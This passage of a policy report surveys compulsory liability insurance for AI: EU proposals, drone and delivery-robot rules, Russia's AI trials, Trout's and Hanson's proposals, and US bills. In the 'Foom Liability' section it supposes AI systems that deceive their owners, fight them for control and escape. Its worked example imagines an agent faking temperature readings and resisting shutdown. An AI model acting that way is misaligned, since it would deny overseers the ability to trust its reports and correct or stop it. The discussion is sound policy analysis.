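Suppose the Commission had listed the refrigeration agent, and 25 businesses had each lost €2 million of stock. Under Article 5(2) they would share €1 million, or €40,000 each. The company could have paid that from its own assets. If the ceiling applied to each business separately, the company would owe €25 million and need a large insurance policy.

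### Affordable premiums

Paragraph 24 of the European Parliament's resolution uses the EU's motor insurance law as the model for requiring all operators of listed high-risk systems to carry insurance. Members conceded that such technology was "currently still very rare" and that the discussion was mostly about the future. They also said that uncertainty about the risks should not make premiums so high that they obstruct research and innovation.

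In paragraph 25, members explained why this might happen. Insurers had too little data on AI to design suitable policies. Members expected that a market left to develop compulsory cover on its own would offer standard policies at disproportionately high prices, and that operators would choose the cheapest policy over the best one. Voss had been more confident in May, when he wrote that the market would develop any new type of insurance needed. But to keep premiums down, the final text only asks the Commission to work with insurers on data and new kinds of policy. Members also rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill the gaps.

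Motor insurance is a poor guide to this problem, because motor insurers can set prices from the records of millions of accidents. The ceilings help more, because they limit how much an insurer can lose on each accident. If an accident can cost at most €3 million and the chance of one is 1% a year, a fair premium is at most €30,000. If the insurer has underestimated the risk by a factor of three, the fair premium is still at most €90,000.

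However, the ceilings give a rich firm the same incentives as a judgment-proof one. An operator with €10 billion in assets would treat a €100 million accident as if it cost €3 million, unless victims had other claims. Some victims would, because Article 2 preserves claims under contracts and product liability law, among others, and the ceilings do not apply to those.

Galbois-Lehalle objected that the ceilings contradict the principle of full compensation. The ceilings also apply only to high-risk systems, while operators of ordinary AI owe whatever national law provides. In a country with generous compensation, such as France or Belgium, someone harmed by an unlisted system could therefore recover more than someone harmed by a high-risk one. An operator might then face less liability if its system were on the high-risk list. In the example of the 25 businesses, the company would owe €50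 million if the agent were unlisted and the company could not disprove fault, but €1 million under Article 5(2) if the agent were listed.

The Parliament had taken a different position in 2017, when it said that, except for property damage, the law should not restrict compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. Galbois-Lehalle concluded that the 2020 draft favoured investment in AI over protecting citizens.

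### The Commission's proposal and its withdrawal

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability together with a revision of the Product Liability Directive. Neither proposal required anyone to buy insurance. The AI liability directive would have left national fault rules in place and made it easier for victims to use them. Courts would have applied a presumption of causality, which the defendant could rebut, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023).

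The Commission had considered combining strict liability for certain AI uses with compulsory insurance, but it postponed the decision. Under Article 5 of its proposal, it would have reported five years after the deadline for putting the directive into national law on whether operators of some AI systems should be liable without fault and whether insurance was necessary. The proposal might still have increased demand for voluntary insurance by helping victims win their claims.

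The Parliament's research service continued to press for a stronger law, and in September 2024 it recommended a broader directive that included strict liability, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The Commission instead announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Many members of the Parliament criticised the decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*.

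### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

The other half of the Commission's package, the revised Product Liability Directive, did become law in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system can therefore claim against the developer without proving carelessness.

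The claimant must prove a defect, meaning that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A developer can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. There is no cap on compensation like the one in the 2020 draft.

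The directive would not help the owners of the spoiled goods in the refrigeration case, because only natural persons can claim under it, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient who fell ill after taking medicine that the agent had allowed to get warm might have a claim against the developer, if the patient could show that the agent was defective.

The directive also does not require developers to carry insurance or to prove in advance that they can pay, although a national compensation scheme might help a patient if the developer could not.

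The revision would also make the 2020 text harder to reuse. Software now counts as a product, so most developers fall under the Product Liability Directive. The exception in Article 3 of the Parliament's draft would therefore exclude many of them from its definition of an operator, leaving frontend operators with most of the strict liability. Making developers share that liability would require rewriting the exception.

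### The Parliament's 2025 study

Before the withdrawal was final, the Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned a study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025). It compared four options: withdrawing the AI liability directive, keeping it as it was, adding a specific fault rule for high-risk systems, and replacing it with strict liability for those systems. Bertolini preferred strict liability, with the specific fault rule as an acceptable second choice. Keeping the directive unchanged ranked last, below withdrawal, because it would give victims little help and, once enacted, could obstruct a better law later.

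Bertolini thinks the revised Product Liability Directive is no substitute, because liability still requires a safety defect in the product. Such defects should be rare in a heavily regulated economy, and an AI system can do harm even when it is carefully designed. The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself, which may be the largest loss when an expensive autonomous machine destroys itself.

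The proposed replacement borrows the 2020 draft's concept of an operator but makes only one operator liable to the victim. Under the Parliament's draft, two operators could each be sued for the whole loss, and both needed insurance against it. With one liable operator, the victim knows whom to sue, and one insurer can price the risk. That operator can pass some of the cost to others in the supply chain and manage the rest through insurance and its own prices.

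Preventing accidents is a smaller part of the argument. Bertolini found no evidence that product liability had led producers to invest more in safety, and gave more credit to safety regulation and concern for reputation. This weakens the claim that liability alone makes firms careful, but it is weaker evidence against insurance, because the tank owners in Michigan reduced their leaks when their premiums began to reflect the risk.

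The new scheme would also cover different systems from those Voss had in mind. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* notes that the study concerns high-risk systems as the EU AI Act defines them. These include software for selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Their insurers would face claims for discrimination and lost income as well as injuries, and the motor insurance model offers little help in pricing the first two.

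Agence Europe took the study as a sign that the Parliament wanted to resurrect the directive. But the study is not binding, and the Parliament still depends on the Commission for a new proposal. Without one, each member state can decide whether AI operators must carry insurance. Bertolini expects national laws to diverge, and points out that Germany has already legislated on automated driving.

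## Insurance duties already placed on drones, robots and AI trials

The EU does not require AI operators to carry insurance, but it has required aircraft operators to do so since 2005, and this rule covers many drones. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004) requires anyone who operates an aircraft in EU airspace to insure against liability to passengers and third parties, such as people on the ground.

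If an aircraft does not belong to a licensed airline, its operator must insure it. The operator is the person who has "continual effective disposal" of the aircraft, and the law presumes that this is whoever registered it unless that person proves otherwise. The Parliament's 2020 draft on AI left much more room for argument over who counted as an operator.

The minimum cover for harm to third parties depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off mass. The amounts are in special drawing rights (SDRs), an International Monetary Fund unit that was worth €1.04 when the European Commission (2008) reviewed the regulation.

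| Maximum take-off mass | Minimum cover per accident |
|---|---|
| Under 500 kg | 0.75 million SDR |
| 500 kg to under 1,000 kg | 1.5 million SDR |
| 1,000 kg to under 2,700 kg | 3 million SDR |
| 2,700 kg to under 6,000 kg | 7 million SDR |
| 6,000 kg to under 12,000 kg | 18 million SDR |
| 12,000 kg to under 25,000 kg | 80 million SDR |
| 25,000 kg to under 50,000 kg | 150 million SDR |
| 50,000 kg to under 200,000 kg | 300 million SDR |
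| 200,000 kg to under 500,000 kg | 500 million SDR |
| 500,000 kg or more | 700 million SDR |

The Commission explained that the scale reflects how much damage an aircraft of a given weight could do. At the top of each weight class, the minimum cover is between 1,000 and 3,200 SDR per kilogram. The scale is much cruder for drones, because nearly all fall into the lowest class. A 2 kg camera drone and a 400 kg cargo drone both need 750,000 SDR of cover, or about €780,000 at the 2008 rate.

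### Light drones

The regulation exempts model aircraft under 20 kg, along with kites, parachutes and a few other categories, but it does not define "model aircraft". Coverdrone, which sells drone insurance in the United Kingdom, where the regulation remains in force, interprets the regulation as applying to any drone in commercial use. Coverdrone has a commercial interest in this reading, but the reading is sensible, since a drone used to survey roofs for money would not normally be called a model aircraft. On this reading, EU law requires no insurance for a 5 kg drone when its owner flies it for fun, but requires €780,000 of cover when the owner uses it to film a wedding for a fee.

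Germany's Aviation Act makes the keeper of a drone, even a hobbyist, strictly liable for damage it causes to others and requires liability insurance regardless of the drone's weight.

Unlike the EU regulation, the German rule combines a duty to insure with a clear rule on liability. The Commission noted in 2008 that the EU had no common rules on liability to third parties, and that several member states required victims to prove fault. If a drone falls on a parked car and nobody was careless, the owner's insurer would pay in Germany but might owe nothing in one of those states, even with the same amount of cover.

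### Hijacking and enforcement

The European Parliament and Council also required policies to cover some specific causes of loss, including terrorism, hijacking and sabotage. Private fliers of aircraft under 500 kg do not need the war and terrorism cover. If an operator cannot buy war or terrorism cover for each accident, it may buy a policy with one limit for all accidents together, and the Commission can adopt special measures if the insurance market fails. Lawmakers would face a similar question about which causes of loss policies for AI agents must cover, because an attacker can take over an agent. A duty to insure would do little for the victims if policies could exclude such attacks.

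Airlines must deposit an insurance certificate with the national authority, and other operators must do so when asked. Member states set the penalties, which can include withdrawing an airline's licence. They must also stop an aircraft from taking off if they are not satisfied that it has adequate cover. This sanction is powerful at an airport, but nobody checks certificates where a farmer launches a crop-spraying drone.

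### Drones and delivery robots in the United States

US federal law does not require insurance for most commercial drone flights. Part 107, the rule under which companies fly small drones within the pilot's sight, has no insurance requirement. Companies that deliver other people's goods by drone may need air carrier authority, which has its own insurance rules.

The Federal Aviation Administration has also written a new rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The rule should help with work such as inspecting infrastructure and delivering goods, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The agency sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the rule's contents were not yet public, so it was unclear whether it would require insurance.

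Several states require insurance for the small robots that deliver food and parcels along pavements. The Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* requires each operator to hold at least $100,000 of general liability insurance for damages "arising from the combined operations" of its robots. Florida, Ohio and Texas set the same minimum. The Virginia section makes no exception for small fleets and sets no specific penalty for operating without insurance.

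Virginia requires each robot to have its own number and visibly identify its operator, so an injured pedestrian knows whom to sue. Robots may not exceed 10 miles per hour on the pavement, which limits how badly they can hurt anyone.

The minimum is low, however, because it applies to the whole fleet. A company with 500 robots could comply with $200 of cover per robot. If a faulty software update made ten of them each hit a pedestrian, and each claim was $50,000, a minimum policy would pay a fifth of the total. The EU minimum applies to each aircraft and each accident, so ten drones that caused the same injuries would have ample cover.

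Virginia's requirement of general liability insurance may also cause problems now that some insurers exclude AI from those policies. A policy that excluded every claim involving the use of AI would be nearly worthless for a self-steering robot. It presumably would not satisfy the statute either, but an operator might not notice the exclusion until someone was hurt.

Since November 2023, South Korea's law on intelligent robots has allowed safety-certified outdoor mobile robots to use pavements. The businesses that run them must take out insurance or join a mutual scheme to cover injuries and property damage.

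### Russia's AI trials

Russia comes closest to requiring insurance for AI as such. A 2020 law lets the government create "experimental legal regimes", in which selected participants test new technology in a defined area for a limited time, exempt from some ordinary rules. A 2024 amendment, in force since 5 January 2025, made insurance for harm to other people compulsory in these trials, according to Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025).

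According to an official explanation, *Предусмотрено страхование рисков при реализации экспериментального правового режима*, the duty applies to participants that are companies or sole traders. The amendment itself sets no minimum sum. The provision, quoted by Чугунов (2025) in *Возможные направления страхования рисков применения технологий искусственного интеллекта*, requires the programme for each trial to set the minimum and list the risks and events that the insurance covers. The provision expressly includes harm from products developed with AI.

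A draft programme for driverless vehicles gives an idea of the amounts. In Минэкономразвития России's *Об установлении экспериментального правового режима*, the economy ministry proposed at least 10 million roubles of cover for each vehicle, a little over $100,000 at 2025 exchange rates. The company would have to keep the policy in force for the whole trial. It would also have to show it to a testing laboratory before the laboratory assessed the vehicle, and no vehicle could join the traffic without the laboratory's approval. This would make insurance much harder to avoid than it is for a light drone. (Some American states accept a bond instead of insurance for similar tests.)

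If AI used in a trial injures someone or damages property, the regulator must set up a commission to find out what happened, and the commission's conclusions can lead to the participant's suspension. Because this sanction follows an accident, it does not apply to a participant that has let its policy lapse but has not yet caused injury or damage.

*Страхование гражданской ответственности за причинение вреда при внедрении искусственного интеллекта* (Баттахов and Овчинникова, 2024) identifies a more basic gap in Russian law, which does not make clear who is liable. Under the Civil Code, a liability policy can cover the buyer or another person, but it pays only if the person it covers owes the compensation. If a hospital in a trial insured itself and a court then held the software's developer liable, the hospital's policy would not pay the patient.

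They also want the statute, rather than each programme, to set the insured sums and events, because the insurance is compulsory for participants. This would make the duty more predictable, but a single sum would be a poor fit for both a driverless lorry and a medical trial. They propose extending the duty to environmental damage as well.

*Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025) reports that Russian trials are mostly in transport, health and logistics. One of the health programmes that Баттахов and Овчинникова describe covers remote consultations and remote patient monitoring. The amendment, unlike drone and robot laws, can therefore apply to software that is not part of a physical machine.

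But this duty applies only to companies that join a trial. The refrigeration company could run its agent in Russia under the ordinary rules without buying a policy. Russia also did not extend the duty when it regulated large AI models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the president signed a law on models with at least 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

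Legislators removed detailed rules on who would be liable from that law before passing it, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The law firm lists duties for developers whose models qualify as "sovereign" or "national", including security measures, operating rules and technical documentation, but it does not list insurance. Russia thus seems to require insurance for supervised trials but not for models that may have millions of users.

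### Prices, compliance and claims

There is very little evidence on how well these duties work. Neither the EU regulation nor the Virginia statute requires anyone to publish premiums, claims or the number of uninsured operators. Nobody appears to have studied drones or delivery robots the way Yin and colleagues studied Michigan's fuel tanks, so it is unknown whether insurance has made drone and robot operators more careful.

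The law firm KKMP knew of no separate insurance product for AI risks on the Russian market, although it thought existing kinds of insurance could cover them. So participants in Russian AI trials probably buy ordinary liability policies.

The nearest published price is for a different product, cyber insurance for Russian securities registrars, which Чугунов says costs between 0.5% and 1.5% of the insured sum a year. Before selling a policy, the insurer can arrange a simulated attack and a security audit, and the results affect the premium. At the same rates, 10 million roubles of cover for a driverless vehicle would cost between 50,000 and 150,000 roubles a year, but there is no good reason to think that the two risks are equal.

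### Which AI systems resemble drones

Drone insurance is fairly easy to design because a drone has a known weight, flies in one place at a time, does limited damage if it falls, and usually has an operator whom the authorities can identify.

Even for drones, weight is an imperfect guide to the losses they can cause. In December 2018, Gatwick Airport near London closed after reported drone sightings, which disrupted about 1,000 flights, though no drone hit anything. The airport closed because of where people thought the drone was, so the losses would have been the same whether it weighed 1 kg or 20 kg.

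For AI models, the closest thing to weight is the number of parameters, which Russia uses in its 2026 law, but it would be a poor basis for setting insurance. The refrigeration agent would have spoiled the same $50 million of goods whether it ran on a model with 1 billion parameters or 1 trillion. The loss depended on the agent's control of eleven warehouses, each holding about $4.5 million of goods.

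This suggests the refrigeration agent is more like a drone than it first seems. It has one operator, and an insurer could visit the warehouses and value the stock. A legislature could set the minimum cover according to what an agent controls, much as the EU sets it by weight. An estimate based on the stock would miss some of the harm, such as injuries to patients who took spoiled medicine, but it would be a reasonable start. Driverless vehicles, surgical robots and AI systems that run a single factory are even more like drones.

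The comparison is weaker for an agent that can act across the internet. A coding agent may have only one operator, but if it can publish software that other companies install, nobody can work out the largest possible loss by inspecting that operator's premises. There is also no moment like a drone's take-off when an official could ask for an insurance certificate.

One flaw in a general-purpose model with millions of users can cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 drones, each with a 0.1% chance a year of a crash that costs €100,000. The insurer expects ten crashes and €1 million in claims a year. If all the drones run the same software and a bad update crashes them all, the claims come to €1 billion.

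Drone insurers therefore already face this problem, but they can count the drones and limit how many they cover. The developer of a hosted model can count its customers, though it may not know what they have connected the model to. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, it cannot count or recall the copies, and there is no register of who is running them.

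## Insurance duties for frontier developers: broad and narrow

Drone and robot laws put the duty to insure on whoever runs the machine. More recent proposals would put it on the companies that train the most capable AI models. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, supports this change for much the same reason that Wagner criticised the European Parliament's focus on operators. Trout adds that an operator can do less to prevent harm when the developer knows far more about the model.

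### Hanson's "Foom Liability"

The economist Robin Hanson made an early proposal of this general kind in *Foom Liability* (2023), though it applied to the owners of AI systems as well as their builders. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system tasked with improving itself finds a secret and very powerful way to do so. It rapidly becomes far more capable, its goals change, and it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson was less worried about this than some others, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and cost little if it was low.

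No court can award damages after human extinction, so Hanson aimed at near misses. For every AI that escapes, there should be many that try to deceive or resist their owners and do only limited harm. If those accidents are expensive enough, owners will work to prevent them, and so make the worst case less likely too. Hanson proposed strict liability, with damages set by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

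*H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed extra sum, and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself; it acted as an agent; it had a wide range of tasks; it deceived people intentionally; it changed its values greatly; it fought its owners for control or stole other people's property; and its owners monitored it negligently.

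Suppose the law set *M* at $1 million and *F* at 2, and the refrigeration agent did $50 million of damage. If a court found two conditions met, that the system acted as an agent and that the company monitored it negligently, the company would owe ($50 million + $1 million) × 2², or $204 million. If the agent had also faked the temperature readings and resisted being switched off, the company would owe $51 million × 2⁴, or $816 million. Because such sums can exceed what a firm owns, Hanson would require anyone at substantial risk of liability to prove that they could pay, normally through insurance. Some American states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so the law would need an exception for damages of this kind.

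The formula would cover much more than near misses, since almost any accident with an AI agent meets at least one condition. It would also leave out some of the most important cases. If a company caught its AI trying to escape before anyone was hurt, it would owe nothing and might keep the incident quiet. Hanson replied that companies would still want to prevent the incidents they could hide, in order to avoid the ones they could not. People who take foom seriously raise a harder objection. They expect that an AI clever enough to escape would wait until it was likely to succeed, so there may be few near misses to penalise.

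### Critical AI Occurrences

Trout's 2024 paper focuses on catastrophes that are still insurable and uses nuclear power as its model. It defines a Critical AI Occurrence as an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature might identify these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what they affect (such as the electricity grid).

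For these events only, the developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and limited. Strict liability would remove most defences, although the developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit the damage. Exclusive liability means that victims could claim only from the developer. This channelling would reduce litigation, and insurers could commit more money to the developer because they would not also be covering its suppliers and customers for the same accident. The drawback is that a careless operator would owe the victims nothing.

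Trout proposed compulsory insurance for developers and a cap on their liability, set well above what they could pay. Such a cap should not encourage carelessness, because a company can't pay more than it owns anyway. On this view, raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful. Private insurers could cover perhaps a tenth of that sum for one company, and Trout looked to government schemes for risks that the market could not insure.

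Unlike Hanson, Trout would not multiply the damages. If an AI system nearly brought down the electricity grid but did only $3 million of damage, the developer would owe $3 million.

Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because some developers are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay for the harm they cause, and partly because the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks, since they hesitate least. The second reason is a form of the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. A premium makes such a company pay now for the risk of a disaster it would otherwise discount.

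Trout also expects insurers to act as private regulators, as American Nuclear Insurers does by employing nuclear engineers, inspecting power stations and adjusting premiums based on the results. But nuclear operators also answer to a powerful public regulator, so it is hard to know how much of their safety record is due to the insurer.

### Trout's two mandates

The 2025 paper compares a poor design for compulsory AI insurance with a better one. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance but did not fund the research.

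| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or systemic harm from AI agents |
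| Accepted insurers | Almost any, including captives | Only those with a high financial rating, and no pure captives |

Insurers would probably sell the broad cover readily. Trout expects several to compete for customers and for data on losses, and to wait for claims before putting much work into pricing. They would move AI risks out of ordinary policies into separate ones, which would at least make it clearer who had cover. But they would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Even if it did not, a limit of $100 million would give them little reason to study catastrophes closely. An insurance insider told Trout that the job might go to someone already busy with other work.

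The largest developers would use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, instead of buying these policies. A captive with enough money could pay victims as well as any other insurer, but Trout objects that it would do little to restrain its parent. If executives underestimate a risk, or are rushing to beat a competitor, an insurer they control is unlikely to refuse cover until they fix the problem. The bar on captives therefore makes sense only if it is meant to prevent accidents as well as to pay for them. It would also stop developers from relying on their own assets, which financial responsibility laws often accept as proof of ability to pay, so a developer with $2 billion set aside would still have to buy a policy.

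Under the narrow design, developers would have difficulty finding insurers to sell them cover. Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with a typical 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million, so a law requiring $2 billion could stop frontier development altogether, which Trout does not want.

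Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together, and threatening them with a joint underwriting association if they do not. The association would be a pool in which the state required insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. It would charge higher premiums than a mutual and would probably invest less in preventing losses.

Either body would almost certainly be the only seller. Trout considers this an advantage, because competing insurers have less reason to pay for safety research when their rivals can use the results and undercut them. It could be a disadvantage under a fault rule, because courts often judge care by industry practice, and a single insurer could keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low. Strict liability would remove that incentive, which is a good reason to adopt it along with the narrow mandate.

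The price of a $2 billion policy would also do little by itself to encourage precautions. In the earlier worked example, the policy would raise what the $200 million precaution is worth to the developer from $50 million a year to only about $60 million. The insurer would have to make the precaution a condition of cover. The narrow design therefore depends on an insurer that knows which precautions to require and is willing to refuse cover to a developer that won't take them.

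### Pricing, lobbying and public regulation

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do this because, based on the record of cyber insurance, they expect insurers to struggle to tell how risky each AI company is. Trout concedes that the problem is serious but replies that a government agency would struggle too, because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. A mutual insurer could borrow the companies' engineers. Insurers could also require specific protections, as cyber insurers already require customers to use more than a password to log in. Even a crude premium, based on a company's size and the sectors it serves, could discourage the company from deploying a risky system too widely.

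Past catastrophes partly support Trout's argument. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of cyber premiums. Insurers did much worse with risks they had not thought about, such as the 11 September 2001 attacks and the long Covid lockdowns. Trout therefore suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats.

The cyber figures show that insurers charged enough in total, but they don't show whether insurers could tell careful customers from careless ones. Cyber insurers can also spread losses across many customers. If five AI developers each paid $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover, one full claim would use up two years of everyone's premiums.

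Another worry is that insurers would lobby to limit their policyholders' liability. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. That evidence is only partly relevant to a mutual owned by AI developers, because it would combine an insurer's interest in fewer claims with the developers' political influence.

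Trout takes more seriously the danger that private regulation would stop governments from building their own expertise. But private regulation and government expertise can support each other. CSIS points out that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that states and local governments usually adopt the model safety codes such private bodies write. The codes became law because governments chose to enact them, so an AI insurer's standards would not remove the need for a capable regulator.

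### Three accidents under the two designs

The table applies the two designs to three hypothetical accidents, using limits of $100 million and $2 billion. It ignores deductibles and assumes that a court holds the developer liable.

| Accident | Damages | Broad mandate pays | Narrow mandate pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to one person's suicide | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
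| An agent damages the systems of 8,000 firms | $4 billion | $100 million to $200 million | $2 billion |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | $50 billion | Probably nothing | $2 billion |

In the suicide case, the broad policy pays the family in full unless the insurer has excluded self-harm. The narrow policy pays nothing because a single death is not a catastrophe under the statute. The lack of coverage may not matter if the defendant is a large developer with $10 million to spare, but it matters if the défendant is a small company that offers a companion chatbot. If 500 families each won $10 million over the same flaw, a $100 million policy would give each of them $200,000. The narrow policy might then pay as well, depending on whether the law counted the 500 deaths as one catastrophe.

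In the second case, suppose the agent published faulty software for one customer, and 8,000 other firms installed it and lost $500,000 each. The developer's broad policy would pay each firm $12,500. The customer's own compulsory policy might double that, if the customer was also liable. The narrow policy would pay each firm $250,000. For smaller accidents, the broad policy would pay more than the narrow one. If the total loss was $300 million and the statute defined a catastrophe as $500 million or more, only the broad policy would pay. Neither policy would pay if the court refused to award damages for purely financial losses, as American courts often do.

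The biological weapon is the clearest case for the narrow design, because insurers exclude such weapons wherever they can. Even so, $2 billion is only 4% of the damages. The developer might also escape liability under a fault rule by arguing that the criminal, not the model, caused the deaths. A narrow insurance mandate would therefore need a liability rule like the one Trout proposed in 2024. But if that rule made the developer exclusively liable, victims could not sue a careless laboratory that had supplied the materials.

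Trout gives small accidents low priority because customers and competition already push companies to prevent them, and because existing policies probably covered most of them in 2025. The second reason has weakened as insurers have begun to exclude AI. A legislature could combine a modest duty for deployers with a large one for frontier developers, but many small firms could not afford $100 million of cover. Professional liability cover for technology companies usually costs between 0.3% and 3% of the limit, so the refrigeration company, with $2 million in assets, would pay $300,000 to $3 million a year.

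### American law in 2025 and 2026

No US federal or state law requires frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance or prove they can pay for harm their models cause. The states that have regulated these companies have relied on disclosure, audits and fines.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to report their models' risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it does not focus on liability for harm, unlike SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

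New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to have safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and takes effect in January 2027. Under the revised version, developers will pay a fee to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). The department also supervises New York's insurers, so it would be well placed to administer an insurance duty if the state added one.

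Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law requires annual independent audits and bars companies from developing or operating a frontier model until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Officials could also ask for an insurance certificate at that point, much as they can before an aircraft takes off. In Massachusetts, both chambers had passed an economic development bill with similar audit rules by the end of July.

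Several bills that would have changed developers' obligations more radically failed:

- New York's A 3356 would have required a licence for high-risk AI systems. Under the text of the New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025), the state would have considered an applicant's ethics, experience, character and general fitness before granting a licence. The application did not have to include proof that the applicant could pay for harm.
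- New York's A 8833 would have made developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, offers states a strict liability rule for catastrophes.
- Illinois's SB 3502 and SB 3590 would have set rules for product liability claims against AI developers.
- Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety and transparency documents.

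OpenAI supported SB 3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill defined critical harms to include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion of property damage, roughly the disasters that Trout's narrow mandate is meant to cover. If the bill had passed, a developer that met its conditions would have had little catastrophic liability left to insure in Illinois.

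In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let people bring product liability claims against AI companies. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill's text, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (U.S. Senate, 2025), provides for both developer and deployer liability and has a separate title on "unconscionable" limits on liability. The bill could therefore increase demand for insurance without requiring anyone to buy it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, deals with emergency shutdowns. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

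State legislators have also proposed many new rights to sue over AI, for example over intimate deepfakes and companion chatbots. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026) advises insurers to consider adding AI-specific terms to their policies in response. If those terms are exclusions, companies could face more claims with less cover.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would require large frontier developers to hire independent verification organisations, which are government-licensed private bodies that assess how well developers control catastrophic risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists audits, civil penalties and whistleblower protection among the draft's other measures, but lists no insurance duty. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*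 argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer, unlike a verification organisation, loses money if it misjudges a developer's safety.

The draft would leave product liability claims intact, but for three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That might include a law requiring insurance before a company trains a model. A state would be more likely to keep a law requiring insurance before a company offers a model to customers, because the draft preserves state rules on deployment.

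## Who must carry the insurance

A state that requires insurance before a company offers an AI model to customers still has to decide which company must buy it. Suppose the refrigeration company sells its agent, built on a rented model, to the eleven warehouses, which run it themselves. The duty could then fall on the model's developer, on the refrigeration company as deployer, or on the warehouses as operators. Five tests help with the choice:

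| Test | Developer | Deployer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the risk? | Controls how the model behaves | Controls the agent's instructions, tools and safeguards | Controls what the agent may touch and who watches it |
| Who knows most about it? | Knows the training and test results | Knows how the agent has performed for its customers | Knows the site and the value of the stock |
| Who can pay? | Usually can, except after a catastrophe | Often cannot | Varies widely |
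| Who can be found? | Easy if the victim knows which model was involved | Usually only through the operator | Easy if it is a business |
| Whose insurance costs least to arrange and police? | A few very large policies | Many medium-sized policies | A huge number of small policies, some of which already exist |

### The case for each party

The owners of the spoiled goods know which warehouse to sue because they stored the goods there. The warehouses also decided to let the agent stop compressors, and any of them could have kept a separate temperature alarm. Each warehouse probably has a liability insurer already, and the value of its stock is a guide to how much cover it needs.

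Operators cannot fix the model itself. If eleven warehouses use the same agent, and a flaw in its model makes it switch off the cooling whenever electricity prices jump, all eleven will pay premiums for a risk that only the developer can remove. Premiums can also be a heavy burden for small firms.

A developer can correct such a flaw for all its customers with one update. It can also spread the cost of insurance through its prices. If insurance cost it $120 million a year and it had 40,000 business customers, it could recover this by charging each $3,000 more a year. But a florist that uses the model to write emails would then pay as much for insurance as a warehouse that lets the model control its cooling, and a warehouse that installed an alarm would save nothing. The developer could charge more for dangerous uses, but it often does not know what its customers have connected to the model.

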